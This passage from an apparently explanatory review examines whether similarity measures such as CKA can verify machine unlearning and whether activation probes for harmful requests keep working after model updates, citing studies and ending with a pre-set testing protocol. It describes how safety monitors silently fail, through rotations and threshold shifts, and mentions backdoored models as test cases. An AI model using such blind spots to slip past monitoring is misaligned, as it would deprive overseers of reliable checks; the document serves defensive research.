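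Xu and colleagues then tried to undo the forgetting by relearning, which is brief fine-tuning on no more data than the forget set contained. They call forgetting reversible if accuracy on the forget set recovers, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins accuracy on the retain set. The table shows results for Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, after 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, each carried out by gradient ascent. Before unlearning, its accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%. The distance is the PCA shift averaged over layers.

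| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Distance after unlearning | Distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy collapsed in all three models, on the retain set as well as the forget set, but relearning on the forget set restored it in the first two. The distance before relearning already separated those two from the third. CKA also stayed high or recovered in the first two, but stayed low in the third, where the damage was irreversible. Membership inference was misleading. After relearning, it separated forget-set from retain-set text better on the third model than on the original, although the third model could predict almost none of either.

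The distances can't be compared between models. Qwen3-14B recovered to 77.0% accuracy from a distance of 40.4, while a Llama model with a distance of 1.26 recovered to 43.6%. The two runs used different unlearning methods, but the distance also depends on the scale of a model's activations, so a developer would need to find a separate threshold for each model.

Ideally, unlearning permanently removes knowledge of the forget set and does little damage elsewhere. Xu and colleagues saw something like this only with a method that updates the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell to 27.8% and recovered to only 31.5% after relearning on unrelated data. They call this loss "seemingly irreversible", and the "seemingly" is needed because the relearning data left out the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the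 retain set also fell by 14 points, which is not negligible.

### Ten retrained models as a reference

A single retrained model is an incomplete standard, because retraining with another seed gives a different result. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) therefore trained ten reference models on CIFAR-10 without the airplanes, which took less than one hour on one data-centre GPU. CKA between pairs of these models on airplane images was usually between 0.78 and 0.84, so a successful unlearning method should score about 0.80 against a retrained model, not 1.

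All seven unlearning methods fell below that range. Yong and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each model's last hidden layer to identify all ten classes, including airplanes.

| Model | Output accuracy on airplanes | CKA with retrained models, airplanes | Probe accuracy on airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 70.2% |
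| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 0.443 | 49.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 0.017 | 54.2% |

The untouched original model has a CKA of 0.580, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.580 to 0.800. POUR-D's score is 23% of the way up that range. SCRUB scores lower than the original, yet its probe accuracy is within a point of the retrained model's. POUR-P has the second-highest CKA of the seven methods but the worst probe result.

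CKA on the forget set compares airplanes only with other airplanes, so it can't measure whether airplanes as a group are still separate from birds and ships, which is the separation the probe relies on.

This limitation affects Yong and colleagues' own proof that outputs are insufficient. They take a retrained model and add the same vector to its activations for every forgotten image, in a direction that the output layer ignores. Centring removes this shift, so CKA, which they compute separately on the forget set and the retain set, is exactly 1 on both. Computing CKA on the two sets together would reveal the shift.

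Another of their measures would detect it too. It compares the direction in which unlearning moved the average activation with the direction in which retraining moved it. For SCRUB, the cosine similarity was 0.93 on airplanes, close to the 0.96 for another retrained model. On the retained classes it was −0.28, compared with 0.54 for the other retrained model. SCRUB had moved the airplane activations in roughly the same direction as retraining, but it had also moved those of the other classes in a way that retraining didn't.

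### CKA against SVCCA

When Yong and colleagues repeated the comparison with SVCCA instead of CKA, the unlearned models looked more similar to the retrained reference. This was because the benchmark, a second retrained model, scored lower under SVCCA in the last two layers. Its lead over the unlearned models narrowed, so the problem would have looked smaller to a developer using SVCCA.

Yong and colleagues prefer CKA because it passed Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on image classifiers and SVCCA failed it. CKA also outperformed SVCCA in ReSi's tests of training differences on ResNet18, the architecture that Yong and colleagues used. A measure that exaggerates the chance differences between retrained models makes failed unlearning hard to detect.

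A measure that gives retrained pairs a higher score isn't necessarily better at detecting failures. Suppose retrained models score between 0.60 and 0.62 with one another under SVCCA, and an unlearned model scores 0.50 against them. SVCCA would easily detect the failure, even though all the scores are low. Yong and colleagues worked out the normal range for CKA but not for SVCCA, so their comparison doesn't show which is more sensitive. SVCCA's result could also change with its variance cutoff.

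The evidence from randomly initialized models may not fully apply either, because the CIFAR-10 models started from weights trained on CIFAR-100. If they all started from the same weights, their low-variance directions had a common origin and may hold real traces of later training, though these directions barely affect CKA.

The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of measure. In the first three of the four layers that Yong and colleagues examined, even the original model, before any unlearning, had a CKA of about 0.9 with the retrained reference. They used the last hidden layer because the output layer takes it directly as input and because the methods differ most there.

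That is a sensible choice, but early layers may score high because they detect edges and colours, which a network learns whether or not its training data includes airplanes. The scores may also reflect similarity already present in the images, which gave Cui and colleagues' random networks a CKA of 0.99. In either case, a CKA of 0.9 in an early layer is not evidence of successful unlearning.

### Methods graded by the score they pursue

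Davari and colleagues showed that training can push CKA towards a chosen value with little effect on accuracy. An unlearning method can similarly do well on a representation score because training on its objective also improves that score. Le and colleagues use CKA to evaluate the unlearning method POUR-D. POUR-D doesn't optimise CKA directly, but they prove that the CKA between its activations and its training target approaches 1 as the activations approach that target.

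*Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) goes further in rewarding distance from the original model, treating a lower CKA with it as better. Its method, EC, pulls the activations of forgotten images towards those of retained images at four depths in the network, which breaks up the original arrangement. On ImageNet, EC's CKA with the original was 0.39, while the retrained model's was 0.86, so EC changed the representation far more than removing the data required.

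The overall score is a harmonic mean of nine results, one of which is 100 minus CKA as a percentage. EC scores 85.8. By the same formula, the retrained model, which is the ideal, would score about 57. That is below SalUn's 59.6, even though SalUn cut accuracy on the retain set from 80% to 40%. The score therefore can't be used to certify unlearning.

EC does have better evidence in its favour. Lee and colleagues also estimated how much information about the forgotten labels remained in the later layers, on a scale where the retrained model is 0 and the original is 1. EC scored 0.05 on ImageNet, compared with 0.40 for the next-best method, though it scored 0.29 on CIFAR-100.

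Kim and colleagues suggested that CKA with the original model could stand in for a missing retrained model. A medical test in *POUR* shows that this can fail badly. Le and colleagues took an image encoder trained on ImageNet and trained only a new output layer on tissue images. The encoder had learned nothing from the tissue to be forgotten, so the ideal encoder after unlearning was the original. That encoder would score 0 when compared with itself, while POUR-D received the best score, 0.63, because it changed the encoder.

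### What relearning speed adds

Testing how quickly a model relearns a class doesn't require choosing a similarity measure. If an unlearned model regains the class faster than a model that never saw it, the unlearned model probably retained some useful information. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned their models on five airplane images and counted the passes through those images needed to reach 90% accuracy on new airplane images.

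| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned airplanes sooner than the retrained models and kept more of their other abilities, which is good evidence that they had not fully forgotten the class. POUR-D recovered faster than SSD despite its slightly higher CKA with the retrained models. SCRUB's fast relearning is weak evidence of retained knowledge, because a model with 0% accuracy on everything else is probably answering "airplane" every time.

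A model's failure to relearn doesn't prove that the information is gone, because an unlearning method can make the model hard to fine-tune without removing it. After unlearning with Amnesiac, the model never recovered within the fine-tuning limit, but a probe could still identify 75% of airplanes from its activations.

In language models, relearning can reveal abilities that weaker tests miss. Xu and colleagues tested a Yi-6B model that had 0% accuracy on the forget set, using paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak prompt, worked examples and storing the weights at lower precision. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, but relearning restored it to 78.2%.

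The result depends heavily on the relearning data. With a tenth as much data as the forget set, accuracy recovered to 67.3% when the data came from the forget set, but stayed below 0.1% when it came from the retain set or an unrelated source. With as much data as the forget set, accuracy reached 79.2% using forget-set data, 75.9% using retain-set data and 65.7% using unrelated data.

Recovery from unrelated data suggests that knowledge survived, because the model can't relearn the removed texts from those data. But the unlearned model had lost nearly all its ability to predict text, and relearning may mainly have restored its general command of English and code. A model that had never seen the forget set could also predict much of it from that general knowledge. Without a retrained reference, we can't tell how much of the 65.7% reflects the particular texts the model was supposed to forget.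 Invented facts would make a clearer test, since a model couldn't work them out from anything else it had learned.

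## Which kind of internal change a safety claim depends on

A developer who updates a model usually wants to reuse earlier work, such as test results, monitoring tools or explanations of how the model works. Each kind of reuse depends on a different part of the model staying the same.

| Claim | What has to stay the same | Direct test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier safety tests still apply | The model's answers to prompts like those in the tests | Rerun a sample of the tests | Harmful answers exceed a limit set beforehand |
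| An old probe or steering direction still works | The concept's direction in activation space and, for a probe, the scores near its threshold | Use it unchanged on the new model | The probe misses more harmful prompts or flags more harmless ones, or steering has less effect |
| A mechanism found in one model holds in another | The components that carry out the computation | Repeat the causal test in the other model | Disabling the matching components leaves the behaviour intact |

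Developers may be tempted to use similarity scores as substitutes for the direct tests, because the scores need no labels and no grading of answers.

### Earlier safety tests

High similarity between hidden layers doesn't guarantee that old test results still apply, because a change to the output layer alone can stop a model from refusing. Old results may also still apply when similarity is low. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares two copies of a small Qwen2 model that learned to classify reviews, one from clean data and one from data with 40% of the labels flipped. CKA at the last layer was 0.260 on reviews where the copies gave different answers and 0.612 on reviews where they gave the same answer. CKA did reflect behaviour here, but a developer who took 0.612 as proof of changed answers would have been wrong about every review in that second group. For Llama-2 on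 question answering, CKA was slightly higher where the answers differed.

Predicting a change in safety from activations is also hard. Yoshida and colleagues trained probes to predict whether fine-tuning had made a model safer, riskier or neither in a given category of harm, such as fraud or malware. The probes read the fine-tuned model's activations after a question about how its safety had changed. On models and categories absent from their training data, the probes were right 45.0% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 47.1% for Gemma 3 12B, which is worse than always guessing the most common outcome (48.4% and 51.0%). They reached about 65% on new categories when their training data included the model, perhaps because they had learned which models had become riskier overall.

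Rerunning some of the tests is more reliable. If 300 harmful prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate for prompts of that kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence. But direct tests cover only what someone thought to test. Ding and colleagues defend general similarity measures because a few chosen tests may not capture every difference between two models. A developer can therefore use a low similarity score to decide where to test more, but can't use a high score in place of the tests.

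### A rotation that breaks an old probe

A probe trained on the old model works on the new one only if the new model still represents the concept in roughly the same direction. Suppose unit 1 of a two-unit layer is positive for harmful requests and unit 2 is positive for long ones. The old probe classifies a request as harmful whenever unit 1 is positive. Fine-tuning then rotates the activations by 90 degrees, which moves each point (a, b) to (−b, a).

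| Prompt | Before | After | Old probe's answer after the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | Harmless (wrong) |
| Harmful, short | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | Harmful (right) |
| Harmless, long | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | Harmless (right) |
| Harmless, short | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | Harmful (wrong) |

The old probe now classifies every short prompt as harmful and is right half the time, the same as guessing. A retrained probe would classify every prompt correctly, because unit 2 now separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

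The main similarity measures don't detect rotation. If a representation is only rotated, linear CKA, CCA and RSA with Euclidean distance stay at 1, and Procrustes distance stays at 0.

Cosine similarity drops to 0 here, but the same rotation may barely lower it in a wide layer. If the rotated plane accounts for 1% of each activation's squared length and nothing else changes, the cosine similarity is 0.99, but the old probe still does no better than guessing. The only dependable test is to run the old probe on the new model.

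### How real probes fare after an update

Real updates seem to rotate concepts by much less than 90 degrees. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe from safe prompts. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, an instruction-tuned version and one that DeepSeek had trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. In these successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

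The probes kept working. Tsatsos measured them by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. The change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those in the training data, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate collection.

A simple formula explains why such a rotation does little harm. If the two classes form round, equally spread clouds and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes, which is 87% at 30 degrees and zero at 90. For the Llama model with the largest rotation, 35 degrees, a new probe had an AUC of 0.930. The formula predicts an AUC of about 0.89 for the old probe, and the measured value was 0.897. But across all the models, the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC.

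Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage. Duan tested four kinds of probe on two models after 12 kinds of update, and counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Large drops occurred in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning and 54% after QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model stored at reduced precision. Reducing the precision alone caused large drops in only 1.9% of cases. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information had mostly survived in a form the old probes couldn't detect.

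The choice of layers may explain part of the conflict. Duan included six layers whether or not they suited the probe, while Tsatsos picked layers where the concept was easy to read in the base model. Duan also used only the last token, and Tsatsos averaged over eight. The test prompts don't explain the conflict. Tsatsos's probes and Duan's most stable ones both used XSTest, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes lost 8.1 points on XSTest after Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on just 256 examples.

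A probe's threshold can stop working even if its AUC stays the same. Suppose a developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, which for normally distributed scores is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the probe flags about 9% of harmless prompts, but AUC doesn't change because the scores keep the same order. CKA can also miss such a shift because it subtracts the mean activations before comparing representations.

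Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this problem in publicly released models. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged changed by at least a factor of two, although AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. In the worst case, the share rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. After an update from one Mistral model to the next, the probe flagged far fewer harmless prompts, but its detection of harmful ones fell from 74% to 37%.

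A repair can also look successful by one measure and not by another. Duan fitted a linear map, without labels, from each updated model's activations back to the original's. By his AUC criteria, this restored all 111 failing probes he tried it on. A similar map preserved AUC in Shire and Kim's tests, but the share of harmless prompts flagged was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought that share to within 4% of the target on average in their first set of models.

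Steering directions may carry over less well than probes, so success with a probe doesn't show that steering will work. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tests steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, here to make it better at mathematics. Vectors taken from the instruction-tuned or mathematical versions of base models gave the base models between 28% and 74% of the improvement they got from their own vectors.

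### Cosine similarity beside CKA

Comparing cosine similarity with CKA can show whether a layer has mainly rotated, because a pure rotation lowers only the cosine. The April 2026 study of noisy fine-tuning used both measures on GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 models, with 20% to 40% of the training examples corrupted. Both measures fell in the same layers, usually the later ones, and fell most when the labels were wrong. Clean copies trained with different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890 with one another, while the noisy copies' CKA with a clean one was as low as 0.11 to 0.42. Rotation can't explain those low scores, so the representations of different inputs must have moved relative to one another.

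The study shows the agreement between cosine and CKA in plots but reports no correlation coefficient. It also centred the activations before computing the cosine, so neither measure could detect a shift common to all activations, which can make a probe's threshold wrong.

Karasan argues that a statistic meant to describe what a network computes should ignore any rotation that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. He points out that such rotations occur in practice. QuaRot and SpinQuant, two methods for compressing language models, rotate the activations and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. The rotation itself doesn't change the model's answers, so old safety tests still apply, but an old probe would almost certainly fail unless the developer rotated the probe's weights too.

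Whether a similarity measure should ignore rotation depends on the safety claim. In a comparison between a model and its fine-tuned copy, a measure that ignores rotation discards information about whether tools built for the original model still work on the copy.

### Mechanisms in another model

A mechanistic finding is a claim that certain components produce a behaviour. To apply it to another model, a researcher needs to know that the matching components play the same role there. Similarity scores and probes can help the researcher decide where to look, but two models can represent the same information and use it differently.

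The evidence on fine-tuned copies is mixed. Tsatsos describes a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues, which found that the same components of a model keep track of which object has which property before and after fine-tuning. But he also cites 2026 work by Hoang Cuong Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, which found that the way a model computes refusal depends on the training method. An explanation of refusal in one copy may therefore be wrong for another, even if both come from the same parent.

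Sparse autoencoders give similarly mixed results. Tsatsos reports that Kissane and colleagues replaced a Mistral chat model's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder trained on its base model. This preserved 98.85% of the model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. The same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. Even a good reconstruction doesn't show that a feature has kept its role. Galichin and colleagues found that features shared by base and chat models can activate in different patterns.

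The direct test is to repeat the intervention. If disabling a component stops refusals in the first model, the researcher disables its counterpart in the second. If refusals continue, the original explanation doesn't fully apply to the second model, although another component may be acting as a backup. For unrelated models, the researcher must first find the counterpart, and the test may fail only because they chose the wrong one.

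### Planting a known change

A result of "no change detected" is informative only if the measure would have detected a change that matters. Ding and colleagues call for "counter-audits", in which researchers collect models known to behave differently and check whether an interpretability tool reflects the difference. They suggest, for example, using models with a hidden backdoor that makes them misclassify certain inputs.

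A developer can do the same before relying on a similarity score. Suppose they are concerned that an update might raise the rate of harmful answers by five percentage points. They fine-tune some copies of the original model until the copies show that increase, fine-tune others on data that leaves the rate unchanged, and compare all of them with the original. If both groups have CKA scores between 0.97 and 0.99, a score of 0.98 for the real update doesn't help show whether it caused the increase. If the damaged copies instead score between 0.88 and 0.93, a score of 0.98 is evidence against that kind of damage.

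A developer can run a quicker version of this test by editing stored activations. They rotate or delete the direction that a harm probe uses, then recompute the similarity score. The rotation example shows that CKA would fail however many prompts they used.

The measure also needs specificity, meaning that it should ignore changes that don't affect the claim. A measure used to decide whether old safety tests still apply should ignore a rotation that the weights compensate for, but one used to check an old probe should respond to it. Karasan deliberately introduced rotations as changes a measure should ignore, and parallel analysis failed this test because the number of components it counted usually changed.

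Shire and Kim show that two reasonable checks can differ greatly in sensitivity. They tested both across many layers and real updates, knowing in each case whether the share of harmless prompts flagged had doubled or halved. The check based on AUC caught 1.9% of the cases where it had, while the check based on the average and spread of the scores for stored harmless prompts caught 91.8% and correctly passed 89.8% of the other cases.

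A few successful detections don't establish high sensitivity. If a measure detects ten planted changes out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The planted changes also have to resemble the real risk. Copies trained on openly harmful examples may change far more than a copy whose refusals weakened during ordinary training.

### Using several measures

Agreement between measures is stronger evidence if they have different invariances. If cosine similarity and CKA both fall, rotation alone can't be the cause. But CKA, CCA, RSA and Procrustes distance may all show no change because they are insensitive to the same kind of change, as in the rotation example.

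Running many measures also makes it easier for researchers to find a score that supports the answer they prefer. Four measures at five layers give 20 scores. If the scores were independent and each had a 5% chance of crossing a threshold by accident, at least one would cross it 64% of the time. Real scores are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but someone who reports only one score can still choose a convenient one. Ding and colleagues warn about this and want formal criteria for choosing measures.

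The solution is to name one main measure in advance and report the others whatever they show. Shire and Kim recorded their plans in dated entries and published all 137, including the predictions that failed. No written rule survives for how they chose the models in their first nine comparisons, and the threshold failed in eight of those comparisons. They chose the next nine by a rule fixed in advance, and the threshold failed in three. The two sets also differed in the type of update and the format of the prompts, so selection may not explain the gap, but the second set gives a more trustworthy estimate of how often the threshold fails for its type of update.

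### A protocol to fix in advance

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a customer-service model and wants to keep its old probe for harmful requests. Before looking at any results, the developer writes down six things:

1. Claim. The old probe, with its old threshold, still works on the new model.
2. Measure. The shares of harmful and harmless prompts that the probe flags. CKA and a retrained probe may help to explain a failure, but they don't decide the result.
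3. Inputs. At least 2,000 harmless prompts and several hundred harmful ones, in the format that customers use and with none from the probe's training data. At a 1% rate, 2,000 harmless prompts produce about 20 flags, while 200 would produce only about two.
4. Layers. Only the layer that the probe reads. A similarity score that searches over layers would need a correction for the search.
5. Baseline. The original model's results on the same prompts, and results from copies retrained with other seeds, which show how much the rates vary between ordinary training runs. A shuffled baseline would only show that the two models are related, which the developer already knows.
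6. Threshold. The claim fails if the probe flags more than 2% of harmless prompts or if detection of harmful ones falls by more than five percentage points.

The developer then deliberately introduces a change just large enough to break one of these limits and checks whether the procedure detects it. If it doesn't, the developer needs more prompts or a better measure before testing the real update. If the developer changes any of the six choices after seeing the results, the revised procedure needs to be run on new prompts.
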